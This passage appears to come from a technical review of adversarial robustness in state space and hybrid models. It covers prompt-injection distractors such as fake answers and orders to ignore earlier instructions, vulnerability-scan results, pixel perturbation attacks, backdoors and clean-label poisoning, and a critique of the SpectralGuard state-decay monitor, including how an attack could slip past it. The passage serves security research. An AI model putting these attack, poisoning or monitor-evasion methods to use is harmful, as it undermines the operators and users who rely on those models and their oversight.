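| All three combined | 0.743 ± 0.165 | 0.510 ± 0.073 | 0.165 ± 0.174 |

The combined distractor resembles the plain-language triggers in RoBench-25. It raised attack success by 0.253 on Jamba and by 0.107 on the smaller Llama, and lowered it by 0.107 on the larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama. Le Mercier and colleagues call this clean evidence of a weakness specific to state space models. Their remark that these distractors made attacks on the Transformers less successful is true only of the larger Llama.

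The fake answer accounts for most of Jamba's increase. Used alone, it multiplied attack success by 1.46 on both Jamba and the larger Llama, which has no recurrent layers, so fake answers can also help an attacker against a pure Transformer. The larger Llama only looks resistant to the combined distractor because the order to ignore earlier instructions backfired. That order nearly halved attack success when used alone, and Le Mercier and colleagues acknowledge that it explains the reversal.

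The spreads are wide, and Le Mercier and colleagues don't say which results they cover. They most likely cover the nine combinations of three user tasks and three attacker tasks. If so, Jamba's increase is about 3.8 standard errors, the smaller Llama's is 2.3, and the larger Llama's decrease is 1.3. The claim about architecture depends on whether the distractor helped more against Jamba than against the Transformers. Jamba's increase exceeds the smaller Llama's by 0.146, which is only about 1.8 standard errors. Comparing the models within each combination of tasks might be more precise, but would require the individual results.

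The score doesn't measure forgetting either, because a fake answer can make an attack work by suggesting that the user's task is finished. The model then moves on to the next instruction while still remembering the first. A researcher could check this by asking the model, after the planted instruction, to state the user's original task. If the model can do so, the distractor didn't erase that task.

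### What a matched pair would show

Besides having different layers, Jamba and the two Llamas come from different companies and differ in size, training data and instruction tuning. Tuning alone could greatly affect attack success, because a developer can train a model to ignore instructions that appear inside data. Attack success also depends on how well a model does the attacker's task once it switches to that task.

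The relevant quantity is a difference between differences:

D = (hybrid with distractor − hybrid without) − (Transformer with distractor − Transformer without)

This removes any constant gap between the models, such as Jamba's higher attack success without a distractor. It doesn't remove non-architectural differences in how the models respond to distractors, and the results suggest that these are large. D is 0.146 for Jamba and the smaller Llama, but 0.214 for the two Llamas, which are both Transformers from the same company. The difference of 0.146 therefore can't safely be attributed to Jamba's recurrent layers.

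The two models in a matched pair would have the same data, tokenizer, size and instruction tuning, but one would have gated recurrent layers where the other has attention. A clearly positive D across several pairs would be good evidence that the architecture matters. Comparing models with attention in an eighth, a quarter and half of their layers would also show whether resistance rises with the share of attention. Ai2 has released the training data and code for its Olmicro hybrids, so researchers could train all-attention versions of the smaller ones at a manageable cost.

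A positive D would not show how the attack works. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the test while preventing the distractor from shrinking the hidden state, as suggested for Mamba in the previous section. If attack success then falls to its level without a distractor, forgetting probably caused the increase.

### Vulnerability scans of Mamba-based models

Promptfoo, a testing company, makes a stronger claim in *Underestimated LLM Security Flaws*, an entry in its catalogue of vulnerabilities. The entry describes Mamba-2 and hybrid models as distinctly susceptible to two kinds of prompt injection, says that Llamba-3B is less robust than Llama-3.2, and recommends pure Transformers where the threat is high.

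The catalogue entry rests on one paper, the nine-model comparison from the previous section, which Llewellyn and Gray and their co-authors published in October 2025. They used Garak, an open-source vulnerability scanner, and compared models within three groups to limit the effect of training differences:

- Five models with 2.7 to 2.8 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile: Mamba, Mamba-2, two Transformers, and a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention
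- Falcon-Mamba-7B and the Transformer Falcon-7B
- Llamba-3B and the Transformer Llama-3.2-3B

Llamba-3B is a Mamba-2 model that its developers trained to imitate a Llama Transformer, a process called distillation. Although Promptfoo calls it a hybrid, it doesn't combine recurrent layers with attention layers. The only model in the comparison that does is the one in the Pile group.

The results for Llamba are mixed. Llewellyn and Gray found it more robust than Llama-3.2-3B to the attack that asks a model to repeat a word forever. On the attack that elicits raw terminal control codes, it was substantially more robust than other models of similar mathematical ability, which is close to the opposite of Promptfoo's claim. It did worse than those models when asked for code that might rely on nonexistent packages. On the attack that hides an instruction in a translation task, the models with Mamba-2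 components were the most vulnerable among those of similar ability, the part of Promptfoo's claim that has some support. Llewellyn and Gray present these comparisons as charts with 90% credible intervals, without exact figures for the two models.

Promptfoo also misdescribes the control-code attack. It describes an attacker wrapping a malicious instruction in control codes to get it past a filter, but Llewellyn and Gray only prompted the model to produce such codes. Promptfoo warns that attackers could bypass safety training too, but Llewellyn and Gray used base models, so their experiment didn't test safety training.

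The Pile group comes closest to the matched comparison that the prompt-injection test lacked. Its hybrid showed no clear and consistent pattern of vulnerability across the four attacks. The group's two Transformers are similar in size and share training data, yet they behaved quite differently on several attacks. A single matched pair could therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the gates, which is another reason to test several pairs.

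A 2026 version of the paper gives exact figures for two models in this group, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B. These figures show how much it matters that the statistical method weights each group of similar prompts equally.

| Attack | Mamba-2.8B, success rate | Pythia-2.8B, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw control codes | 26% (24–28%) | 24% (24–24%) |
| Repeating a word forever | 58% (56–60%) | 67% (64–69%) |
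| Instruction hidden in a translation task | 43% (39–46%) | 42% (41–43%) |
| Nonexistent JavaScript packages | 5% (4–5%) | 5% (4–5%) |

In a simple average over prompts, the control-code attack succeeded 31% of the time on Mamba and 21% on Pythia, but grouping similar prompts reduced the gap to 2 points. When people grouped the prompts by hand, the attack succeeded less often on Mamba (20%) than on Pythia (23%). The largest remaining difference, on the repetition attack, also favours Mamba.

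### Evidence from deployed systems

All of these results come from models that researchers ran themselves. Neither Le Mercier and colleagues nor Llewellyn and Gray tested a finished product or a model with Gated DeltaNet layers, and neither group reports a real incident in which someone overwrote a model's hidden state. The instructions that some authors have hidden in scientific papers are real prompt injections, but they don't depend on state overwriting.

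The newer hybrids may be closer to Nemotron than to Jamba in how much their attention layers can recover. Attention makes up 25% of the layers in Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and 20% in Ai2's Olmicro models, compared with 21% of Nemotron's sequence layers. But the newer hybrids' Gated DeltaNet layers can also lose a single stored fact when new text writes to a similar key, and no trigger tested so far was designed to cause this.

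A product might also respond differently from a model in a benchmark. Nemotron had to answer immediately in the RoBench-25 test, but an agent that reasons first could use attention to find a rule and then write it down, which would put it back into the recurrent layers. Longer tasks could put such an agent at a disadvantage, because reading hundreds of pages gives an attacker more room and the attention layers more text to search.

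An operator would also struggle to recognise a real case. If an agent reads a web page and then breaks a rule, the cause could be an overwritten state, an ordinary prompt injection or a simple mistake, and the log would look much the same. To tell them apart, the operator would need the full prompt and the exact model version. Rerunning the prompt without the suspicious passage would show whether the passage mattered. Rerunning it with the passage, but with the gates set so that the passage's tokens can't shrink the old state, would show whether forgetting was responsible. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, but customers of a hosted model would have to rely on the provider.

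## Small-perturbation attacks on classifiers and vision models

Unlike the prompt experiments, those on image classifiers used standard attacks, models whose accuracy started well above chance, and fixed and input-dependent recurrences trained on the same data. The results don't rank the architectures clearly, and most of them provide little evidence about forgetting. In the experiment most directly relevant to memory, random noise in the last 32 of an image's 1,024 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy from 67% to 13%, while the same noise in the first 32 barely changed it.

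### Small changes and inserted phrases

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model err. Researchers usually limit its size with a number ε, the most that any pixel value may move. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a common choice is ε = 8/255, or about 3% of the range, which people hardly notice. Given an image x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

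max loss(x + δ, y), with no entry of δ larger than ε

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and pulls back any pixel that goes over the limit. AutoAttack is a stricter test that runs four attacks, one of which needs no gradients, and counts an image as safe only if all four fail. A model's robust accuracy is the share of attacked images it still classifies correctly.

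Adversarial training is the main defence. At each training step, the developer perturbs images to fool the current model, then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies those images correctly. A variant called TRADES also trains on the clean images and penalises any difference between the model's outputs on the clean and perturbed versions. Both methods usually reduce accuracy on clean images somewhat.

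Neither adversarial training against small changes nor a certified radius gives any assurance about inserted text, because planting a phrase in a prompt adds whole tokens. A pixel perturbation can move each gate only a little, but it can move all of them. Finding one also takes optimisation, which the plain-language triggers of Le Mercier and colleagues don't need.

### Five sequence models under adversarial training

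Qi and colleagues trained five small models that read an image as a sequence of pixels. S4, DSS and S5 have fixed recurrences. Mega combines a fixed recurrence with attention, and Mamba's recurrence depends on the input. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 pixels each), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes, 1,024 pixels) and Tiny-ImageNet (4,096 pixels). The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent at each model's best epoch, with ε = 0.031.

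| Model | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, PGD training | 10-step PGD, PGD training | AutoAttack, PGD training | AutoAttack, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 78.8 | 64.7 | 36.2 | 30.9 | 30.6 |
| DSS | 76.0 | 64.9 | 37.3 | 31.7 | 32.6 |
| S5 | 70.3 | 53.9 | 31.5 | 28.9 | 26.6 |
| Mega | 79.1 | 72.5 | 40.5 | 25.8 | 37.5 |
| Mamba | 72.6 | 58.7 | 36.0 | 33.1 | 29.9 |

Adversarial training makes pure state space models much more robust, although Qi and colleagues conclude that these models hardly benefit from it. After ordinary training, all five models score below 1% under AutoAttack, and adversarial training raises the pure state space models to around 30%. That gain is small only in comparison with Mega's. The pure models, which lack attention, also lost 11 to 16 points of clean accuracy, while Mega lost fewer than 7.

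Mega's advantage in robust accuracy depends on the attack. The paper's text describes Mega as the best against both PGD and AutoAttack, but after PGD training it has the lowest AutoAttack score of the five models, and Mamba has the highest. Some of Mega's robustness seems specific to the attack used in training. After TRADES training, Mega has the highest robust accuracy against both attacks.

Mega also suffered from robust overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on attacked training images but stagnates or gets worse on attacked test images. Its robust accuracy under PGD training peaked at 40.5% in epoch 39 and ended at 30.7% in epoch 180, lower than any of the other four. By then its accuracy was over 40 points higher on attacked training images than on attacked test images. With TRADES, its robust accuracy fell only 1 point from its peak, so the main problem is the combination of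 attention and PGD training.

An extreme case of learning the attack occurred on MNIST. After PGD training, S4 correctly classified 99.9% of PGD-attacked digits but only 53% of clean digits and fewer than 1% of digits attacked with AutoAttack, so testing against only one attack can be very misleading.

Qi and colleagues find that input-dependent gating doesn't help, but their results differ between datasets. On MNIST with TRADES training, the fixed models keep 81% to 89% accuracy under AutoAttack, while Mamba keeps 53% and Mega 11%. On Tiny-ImageNet with PGD training, Mamba has 27.5% clean accuracy and the fixed models have about 12%. Mamba also scores higher there under AutoAttack, with 4.1% compared to at most 3.4% for the fixed models, but always giving the same answer would score about 2% because there are 50 classes.

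The five models also differ in more than their gates. For example, S5 has no extra linear layer after the recurrence, and Mega has a feed-forward network as well as attention. To isolate the effect of gating, someone would have to train the same block twice, once with a fixed step size and once with an input-dependent one.

### A cheap substitute for attention

To find out why attention helped, Qi and colleagues measured the difference between the clean and attacked signals before and after each component. The state space layers increased the difference, linear layers reduced it, and attention reduced it more. After PGD training, attention removed over 90% of the difference on training images but only about 60% on test images, so they attribute the robust overfitting to attention. Their error bounds, discussed earlier, don't properly cover Mamba, but these measurements don't rely on them.

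They reasoned that attention helps by rescaling the output, and that something simpler could do the same. Their adaptive scaling module replaces the recurrence's output y_k at position k with

σ(L₁(y_k)) ⊙ y_k + σ(L₂(y_k))

L₁ and L₂ are learned linear maps, σ is an activation function and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The first term rescales each channel and the second shifts it.

The best case was DSS trained with TRADES, where CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 65.1% to 69.4% on clean images, from 37.4% to 41.2% under PGD, and from 32.6% to 37.6% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack result matches Mega's 37.5%, with no sign of robust overfitting. On Tiny-ImageNet, the gains were mostly below 1 point.

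With PGD training, however, the same module on DSS raised accuracy under PGD from 37.3% to 40.7% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 31.7% to 28.5%. Mega showed the same pattern, so the module may bring back some of attention's tendency to fit the training attack. Using sigmoid or tanh as the activation function instead raised both scores.

Qi and colleagues tested the module only on S4 and DSS, so its effect on Mamba is unknown. They also didn't compare it with a plain extra layer of the same size, so part of the gain might come from simply adding a layer. Since the module acts after the recurrence, it can't change how much of the old state is kept. It could therefore be a good defence against small pixel changes but still be unable to recover a fact that the state has lost.

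### The same noise, early or late

Wang and colleagues also fed CIFAR-10 images to sequence models pixel by pixel, but they tested where in the sequence a disturbance does the most harm. They put a learned class token after the last pixel and classified each image from the output at that token. They then added random noise to the first or last 32 pixels (one row of the image) or to the first or last 96. The table gives accuracy in percent.

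| Model | No noise | First 32 | Last 32 | First 96 | Last 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4 | 65.8 | 12.6 | 64.7 | 9.8 |
| H3 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 56.9 | 65.0 | 47.7 |
| RWKV | 47.4 | 46.6 | 15.0 | 46.0 | 13.8 |
| Transformer | 58.0 | 44.7 | 53.5 | 37.0 | 43.1 |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so noise in the bottom row leaves Mamba close to chance. The other 31 rows are intact, and the bottom row of a photograph rarely contains much of the object, so the noise must stop the model from using what it has already read. This fits the recency theorem, but the effect is much larger than ordinary decay would produce, since Mamba classifies the same images well when their last row is clean.

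Forgetting would be a natural explanation that wouldn't require extreme gate values. If each of the 32 noisy pixels kept 91% of the state, only about 5% of the earlier contents would remain. The noise could instead write values large enough to outweigh the old ones. The step sizes during the noise would help distinguish these explanations, but nobody has reported them.

The comparison with other recurrent models doesn't clearly show whether gating is responsible. H3, whose recurrence is fixed, lost only 8.5 points while Mamba lost 54.8, which suggests that input-dependent gates make the difference. But RWKV collapsed too, and its decay rates don't depend on the input in the 2023 version that Wang and colleagues cite. That version computes a weighted average in which a new token can get a very large weight, so it can lose information about earlier pixels even without a forget gate.

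The Transformer had the opposite positional weakness. With noise in the first 96 pixels, it scored 37.0% and Mamba scored 64.7%. Which model is safer therefore depends on where the attacker can write. Prompts usually place untrusted text after the operator's rules, which is the worse order for Mamba.

Wang and colleagues also replaced a quarter or nearly half of an image's pixels with pixels from a picture of a horse. The state space models were much more likely to classify the image as a horse when the horse pixels came at the end, while position made little difference for the Transformer. These pixels come from real photographs, so the recency effect doesn't depend on strange noise.

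Part of the effect comes from placing the class token last. Qi and colleagues instead averaged the outputs over all positions, which should make the final pixels matter less. Language models can't easily do this because they have to predict the next token from the end of the text.

### How vision models scan an image

Practical vision models work on patches, which are small squares of an image. A Transformer compares all the patches with one another, so their order matters little. In a Mamba-based model, each patch can collect information only from the patches before it, as *Visual Attention Exploration in Vision-Based Mamba Models* (2025) explains. Designers compensate by scanning the patches in several directions. Vision Mamba (Vim) scans forwards and backwards, and VMamba scans along four routes.

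VMamba reads image patches in both directions along each route, so a patch at the end of one route is at the start of its reverse, and an attacker has no single late position to exploit. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) removed pixels along one scanning direction, taking a larger share toward the end. VMamba and the convolutional network ConvNeXt were among the most robust models in this test, while the plain vision Transformer (ViT) did poorly. Reading in both directions seems to remove much of the weakness found in the pixel experiment, but a chatbot can't do this because it generates text as it goes.

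*Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (Du, Li and Xu, 2024) was the first broad study of VMamba under attack. Both groups compared VMamba with Swin, a Transformer of similar layout and accuracy. The table gives robust accuracy, in percent, on ImageNet photographs for models with no adversarial training.

| Model size | Du and colleagues, 5-step PGD, ε = 1/255: VMamba | Same attack: Swin | Malik and colleagues, FGSM, ε = 8/255: VMamba | Same attack: Swin |
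|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 28.3 | 7.3 | 42.9 | 28.9 |
| Small | 34.5 | 18.3 | 48.4 | 48.0 |
| Base | 33.8 | 21.6 | 51.2 | 54.8 |

VMamba has a clear lead at the smallest size, but the lead shrinks as the models grow, and in the second study it disappears. These attacks are also weak. When Malik and colleagues ran PGD for 20 steps at ε = 8/255, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. An attacker without the model's weights does far less damage. The tiny Swin still had 72% accuracy on FGSM images made using the tiny VMamba.

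Adversarial training narrows the gap with Transformers in some settings. Malik and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models with TRADES and found VMamba slightly ahead of Swin, and well ahead of ViT, on Imagenette, a ten-class set of full-size photographs. ViT did better on the small images of CIFAR-10. These results weaken the general claim that state space models can't benefit from adversarial training. The earlier comparison behind that claim used tiny models trained from scratch.

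### Which parameters carry the weakness?

Du and colleagues tried to locate VMamba's weakness by blocking one gradient path at a time in the attacker's calculation. If blocking the path through B weakens the attack, for instance, that path was useful to the attacker. The results show robust accuracy (%) under the 5-step PGD attack.

| Model size | Full attack | Without B | Without C | Without Δ |
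|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 28.3 | 32.7 | 29.6 | 31.9 |
| Small | 34.5 | 45.6 | 34.2 | 27.8 |
| Base | 33.8 | 41.8 | 42.9 | 23.2 |

They conclude that most of the vulnerability comes from B, which controls what enters the state, and C, which controls what the layer reads from it. For B this holds at every model size. They also conclude that the step size Δ makes the larger models harder to attack, because attacks on those models succeed more often when the attacker ignores Δ's gradient.

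The conclusion about Δ doesn't follow, because blocking a gradient path changes only the attack and not the model. If the attack improves, the gradient through Δ was misleading the attacker, a well-known problem called gradient masking. A sensible attacker would ignore that path, and the base VMamba would then score 23.2%, barely above the base Swin's 21.6% under the ordinary attack. That would remove most of VMamba's apparent lead at that size. Du and colleagues recommend strengthening Δ's defensive role, but on this reading, doing so could raise a model's score under the ordinary attack without making the model safer.

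A is a fixed weight, so no gradient flows from the image through it, and blocking that path changed nothing. The paper suggests a more complicated reason, that A's gradient is hard for an attack to estimate.

Small-perturbation attacks on VMamba thus seem to work largely through what the model writes to and reads from its state, and may have little to do with forgetting, which Δ controls. But the attacker in this experiment was trying to cause a wrong label and could change each pixel by at most 1/255, so the experiment can't show that Δ is hard to exploit with larger changes or a different aim.

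### Missing and shuffled patches

Du and colleagues found that VMamba did much worse than Swin when they blanked out whole patches, but better when they blanked out the same number of scattered pixels. They attribute the first result to breaks in the scanning path. Data from Malik and colleagues cast doubt on this as a full explanation. With half of the patches missing, at the smaller patch size they tested, the tiny versions of the models scored 43% (VMamba), 1% (ViT), 24% (ConvNeXt) and 85% (Swin). ViT and ConvNeXt don't scan and did even worse than VMamba, so Swin is unusually good at this task.

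Du and colleagues report that VMamba loses accuracy faster than Swin when patches are shuffled, while Malik and colleagues report that it is more resilient. The second group's results are close to a tie. With up to 32 pieces, VMamba leads by less than 2 points at every model size. With 256 pieces, the tiny Swin leads by 10 points, and the larger models are nearly level. The groups also seem to have used different versions of VMamba, which could explain much of the disagreement.

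VMamba was most sensitive to attacked patches near the centre of the image, perhaps because photographs usually have their subject there. Du and colleagues suggest instead that the scan tends to finish near the centre, but this seems less likely because VMamba's four scan routes run from edge to edge and cross the centre midway.

Later work has found more problems with fixed scan orders, though not always in a security setting. *Partial Ring Scan* (2026) points out that rotating an image separates patches that the scan would normally read consecutively, and proposes a scan order that stays consistent under rotation. An attacker who can rotate an image would need no gradients, but would cause an ordinary recognition error rather than one of their choosing.

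### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can influence training can also plant a backdoor. *BadViM* (2025) describes one for Vision Mamba, in which a hidden pattern in an image makes the trained model misbehave. The method chooses patterns at frequencies to which the model is especially sensitive, and it manipulates the hidden state during training. An attacker can therefore target the hidden state for purposes other than erasing it.

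Backdoor attacks usually tamper with labels or plant a visible pattern. *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned* (Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) shows that correctly labelled examples can be enough to poison a model, an attack called clean-label poisoning. The models in the paper have fixed recurrences, so input-dependent gating can't be the cause of this vulnerability.

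In the theoretical setting, a small "teacher" model labels the data and a larger "student" model learns from it. The student has a diagonal transition matrix with entries a₁, a₂, …. It matches the teacher at every sequence length if one entry is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0. Many other values fit the training data but fail on longer sequences, so whether the student generalizes to them depends on which values gradient descent finds.

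Take training sequences of seven numbers. The first example is a 1 followed by six zeros, with the correct label 1. The student's output on it is

a₁⁶ + a₂⁶ + a₃⁶ + …

The gradient pushes each entry in proportion to its fifth power, so an entry twice as large as another gets 32 times the push. If all the entries start close to zero, one of them reaches 1 before the others have moved much, which gives the student the setting that generalises.

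Now add a second example with its 1 in the next-to-last place. Its correct label is also 1, but the student's output on it is

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …

This example pushes every entry up equally, so none dominates, and training can settle on a mixture that fits both examples but gives wrong answers on longer sequences. Slutzky and colleagues prove that this happens for some range of starting weights, which they acknowledge may be narrow. The guaranteed error is also tiny, about 0.001 for a student with eight entries.

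The damage was larger in experiments, where adding such sequences raised the student's error about 39-fold in the theorem's setting and about 33-fold when a small neural network followed the recurrence. In a less restricted setting, the error rose from 0.19 to 16.6, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

They also attacked an S4 classifier trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. They added correctly labeled copies of training images with invisible noise designed to cause errors on a few chosen test images. Nearly all of the noise was in the last 3% of the sequence.

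| Chosen test images | Poisoned images added | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 70% | 10% |
| 10 | 2,500 | 80% | 0% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 90% | 0% |
| 20 | 500 | 25% | 10% |
| 20 | 2,500 | 80% | 0% |
| 20 | 5,000 | 85% | 0% |

Adding 500 images enlarges the training set by only about 1%. However, accuracy is measured on just 10 or 20 images, so a fall from 70% to 10% means six more mistakes and doesn't show that the classifier got worse in general. The method for designing the noise adapts an earlier attack on image classifiers, and the experiment doesn't compare S4 with a Transformer or a convolutional network. The results therefore show that S4 is vulnerable to clean-label poisoning, but not that it is more vulnerable than other architectures.

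Limits on forgetting would not protect against this attack, because it changes which weights the model learns. Mamba may share the weakness, but its input-dependent parameters make the training dynamics harder to analyse. Slutzky and colleagues list that analysis as future work in their NeurIPS 2025 slides.

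## Monitoring how fast the state decays

A trigger that erases the hidden state has to lower the retention factors, and whoever runs the model can read those factors while it processes text. *SpectralGuard*, a single-author preprint by Bonetto from March 2026, proposes a monitor of the same name that reads them. Monitoring the gates is sensible, but Bonetto's theorems prove much less than the paper claims, and the experiments contradict one another so often that the detection scores are weak evidence that the monitor works.

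### What the monitor computes

For each token, SpectralGuard recomputes the step size and the transition Ā_t, then calculates its spectral radius ρ. The simple version monitors one layer and raises an alarm if ρ is below a threshold (0.30 by default) for any of the last ten tokens. It then blocks the output and skips the state update, so the suspicious token can't erase anything from the state.

The full version monitors all 24 layers of Mamba-130M, the small model that Bonetto used for most experiments. It describes each prompt with 48 numbers, the average and variability of ρ in each layer. A logistic regression, a simple classifier, then labels the prompt based on a weighted sum of these numbers.

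Because Mamba's transition is diagonal, ρ is its largest entry. Bonetto's deployed version instead estimates ρ with three rounds of the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix until the largest eigenvalue dominates. Three rounds are too few. With a step size of 0.1 and A's default entries of −1 to −16, the true ρ is 0.905, but three rounds starting from a vector of equal numbers give 0.811. The experiments used exact eigenvalues, so this error affects only the deployed version, and reading off the largest entry would fix it.

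ρ describes only the slowest-decaying number in the state, which is harder to fix. The 16 numbers that Bonetto treats as a layer's state are the state of a single channel. Mamba-130M has at least 768 channels per layer, so each layer's state holds at least 12,288 numbers. A trigger could clear nearly all of them and still leave the largest retention factor close to 1. Averaging over channels would avoid this, but could hide damage to the few channels that store a particular rule.

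The monitor also wouldn't work on Gated DeltaNet without changes. For any β_t between 0 and 1, the largest eigenvalue of that layer's transition matrix is α_t, so overwriting a single stored fact leaves ρ unchanged.

### The horizon of 1.17 million tokens

Bonetto's first theorem extends the elementary memory horizon by comparing what remains of the old state with what later tokens have written. The result is

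H = log(κ‖h_0‖ / (ε√W)) / log(1/ρ)

Here h_0 is the old state, and ε is the signal-to-noise ratio below which the model can no longer read it. W is meant to limit the energy later inputs can add. The condition number κ measures how far the eigenvectors are from perpendicular and equals 1 for a diagonal matrix such as Mamba's.

The first step of the proof correctly shows that if ρ stays constant, the old state's length after t tokens is at most κρᵗ‖h_0‖. The second step is wrong because W is the right limit when the energy of the whole input sequence adds up to 1, but the proof allows each token an energy of up to 1. For example, a single state number that keeps 98% of its value per token and receives an input of 1 each time approaches 50. Its energy therefore approaches 2,500, whereas W is about 25.

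Bonetto also calls H an upper bound on how long memory can last, but this doesn't follow. The formula compares the old state with the most noise that later tokens could add. If they add less, the old state stays readable for longer.

The numbers don't follow from the formula either. The table uses Bonetto's values of κ = 3 and ε = 0.00001 and the assumption that ‖h_0‖ = √W.

| ρ | Horizon that Bonetto reports | Horizon from the formula |
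|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 1,150 tokens | 1,255 tokens |
| 0.98 | 1.17 million tokens | 624 tokens |
| 0.32 | 45 tokens | 11 tokens |

The reported figure for 0.99 is close, because it comes from a simplified formula without κ. The figure for 0.98 is a thousand times longer, although a model that keeps less per token should remember for a shorter time. To reach 1.17 million tokens at that ρ, the old state would have to be more than 10^10,000 times as strong as the noise. Different constants can't rescue the claimed collapse from 1.17 million tokens to 45 either. As long as the constants stay the same, going from ρ = 0.98 to ρ = 0.32 shortens the horizon by a factor of

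log(1/0.32) / log(1/0.98) ≈ 56

Bonetto reports a factor of 26,000. Performance falls off within about a thousand tokens, far short of 1.17 million, and he attributes this gap to a loose worst-case bound. Most of the gap is probably due to a calculation error, since 624 tokens is already in the right range.

For other kinds of recurrence, ρ may not even roughly determine the horizon. Dadwal proves in *The Illusion of State* that memory in a linear SSM decays as k^(m−1)ρᵏ after k tokens, where m is the size of the dominant Jordan block, a measure of how far the matrix is from being diagonalisable. For m = 2 and ρ = 0.98, this expression grows for about 50 tokens before falling. In Mamba, m is 1, so the expression reduces to ρᵏ.

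### What the other theorems prove

In the second main theorem, Bonetto claims that for every detector that sees only a model's outputs, some input makes ρ collapse and still escapes detection. A detector that always raises an alarm is a counterexample, so the theorem needs a limit on false alarms.

With that limit, the core of the argument is sound. If the outputs under attack have almost the same distribution as ordinary outputs, a detector that sees only outputs can't flag them much more often than ordinary ones. But Bonetto also has to show that some input keeps the outputs that close while ρ collapses. Bonetto argues that a gradient search will find one because the functions involved are smooth. However, a search can end at a point that does badly on one of the two goals, and real inputs are discrete tokens. Smoothness therefore doesn't guarantee that such an input exists, and the theorem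 assumes it does without proving it.

Its practical message is still reasonable. A model that has lost a confidentiality rule can produce fluent text that looks normal to anyone who doesn't know the rule. But the theorem covers only detectors that passively observe outputs. An operator could also ask the model to restate the rule at intervals, which the proof doesn't address.

Bonetto's completeness theorem, that SpectralGuard detects every effective attack, assumes that any attack which lowers accuracy by more than 20% must push ρ to the threshold or below for at least one token. Given that assumption, a monitor that sounds an alarm below the threshold catches every such attack almost by definition. Bonetto acknowledges that the assumption rests on experiments and that some attacks might damage memory without lowering ρ. The paper later cites the horizon theorem as proof that any attack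 on memory must lower ρ, but that theorem establishes only the converse, that a low ρ shortens memory. A trigger that writes a very large input can overwhelm the old state without speeding up its decay.

At the default threshold, the assumption also conflicts with Bonetto's recall experiment, in which accuracy was above 80% when ρ was at least 0.95 and below 30% when it was under 0.85. A fall in ρ to 0.5 should therefore push accuracy below 30%, but it wouldn't trigger an alarm set at 0.30. Raising the threshold causes false alarms, because ordinary text has a mean ρ of about 0.9 in the detector trials. In a calibration test, a threshold of 0.887 flagged 33% of ordinary prompts, and a threshold of 0.92 flagged all of them.

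The appendix also contains an arithmetic mistake. It calculates that an estimate of ρ could be as high as 0.56 during an attack, then treats 0.56 as below the threshold of 0.30. The other half of the theorem, which guarantees no false alarms, assumes that ordinary text never crosses the threshold. Neither half applies to the 24-layer classifier, which doesn't use a fixed threshold on ρ.

A last theorem limits how much ρ can change when the step size changes. Bonetto calculates that moving ρ by 0.01 requires changing the step size by at least 0.00000045, and presents this as a barrier to fine manipulation, but the required change is too small to be a barrier. A better limit is easy to derive. A state number with the entry −1 has the retention factor e^(−Δ), whose slope is never steeper than 1, so moving that factor by 0.01 requires changing the step size by at least 0.01. Neither limit shows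 which text could cause the change.

### The claimed attack

Bonetto reports using the model's weights to run a gradient search for token strings that lower ρ. These strings reduced the average ρ from 0.98 to 0.32 and accuracy from 72.3% to 19.8%. The paper's text gives these accuracies for prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, but a table gives the same two numbers for associative recall, a synthetic task in which the model has to remember pairs of items. The two tasks are very unlikely to have produced identical accuracies, so at least one of these descriptions is probably wrong.

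| Task for Mamba-130M | Prompts | Correct without attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative recall | 500 | 72.3% | 19.8% |
| Questions about long documents (LongBench) | 200 | 68.4% | 23.1% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 350 | 61.3% | 18.7% |
| Writing Python functions (HumanEval) | 100 | 48.0% | 12.0% |

The scores without an attack are very hard to believe. Mamba-130M is a base model without instruction training. Even Mamba-2.8B, which is about 20 times larger, scored not far above chance on Le Mercier and colleagues' true/false questions. GSM8K requires a specific number and HumanEval requires a working program, so guessing would score almost zero on either. Le Mercier and colleagues also describe reasoning and code generation as known weaknesses of the far larger Jamba hybrids.

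The LongBench score of 68.4% is also unlikely for an unmodified Mamba-130M. Bonetto's documents were 5,000 to 10,000 tokens long, while Mamba-2.8B has a context window of 2,048 tokens. The much larger Mamba-2 that Ye and colleagues tested failed almost completely on long texts before they modified it.

The scores under attack are odd too. If the slowest-decaying number in each layer kept only a third of its value per token, less than 0.002% would remain after ten tokens. The model could hardly hold a word problem in its recurrent state long enough to solve it, yet it supposedly solved 18.7% of them. Since 0.33 is an average, ρ may have been much higher on some tokens or in some layers. The paper doesn't settle this, because it describes the layers in two incompatible ways. In one description, the initial layers keep a ρ of about 0.95 and the collapse happens in layers 4 to 10. In the other,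 layers 1 to 8 fall to about 0.32.

The cause of the drop in accuracy is also unclear. The search started from short reasoning prefixes of 5 to 10 tokens, and Bonetto doesn't say where they were placed relative to the problem. If the prefix came first, it couldn't have made the model forget a problem it hadn't read yet. If the search changed the problem itself, accuracy could have fallen because the problem no longer made sense. Random tokens in the same position would have been a simple control.

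### Lowering ρ directly

To test for causation, Bonetto capped ρ without changing the model's weights. Whenever ρ exceeded a target, he multiplied the whole transition matrix by the target divided by ρ. This is a good test because it changes the decay while keeping the text the same.

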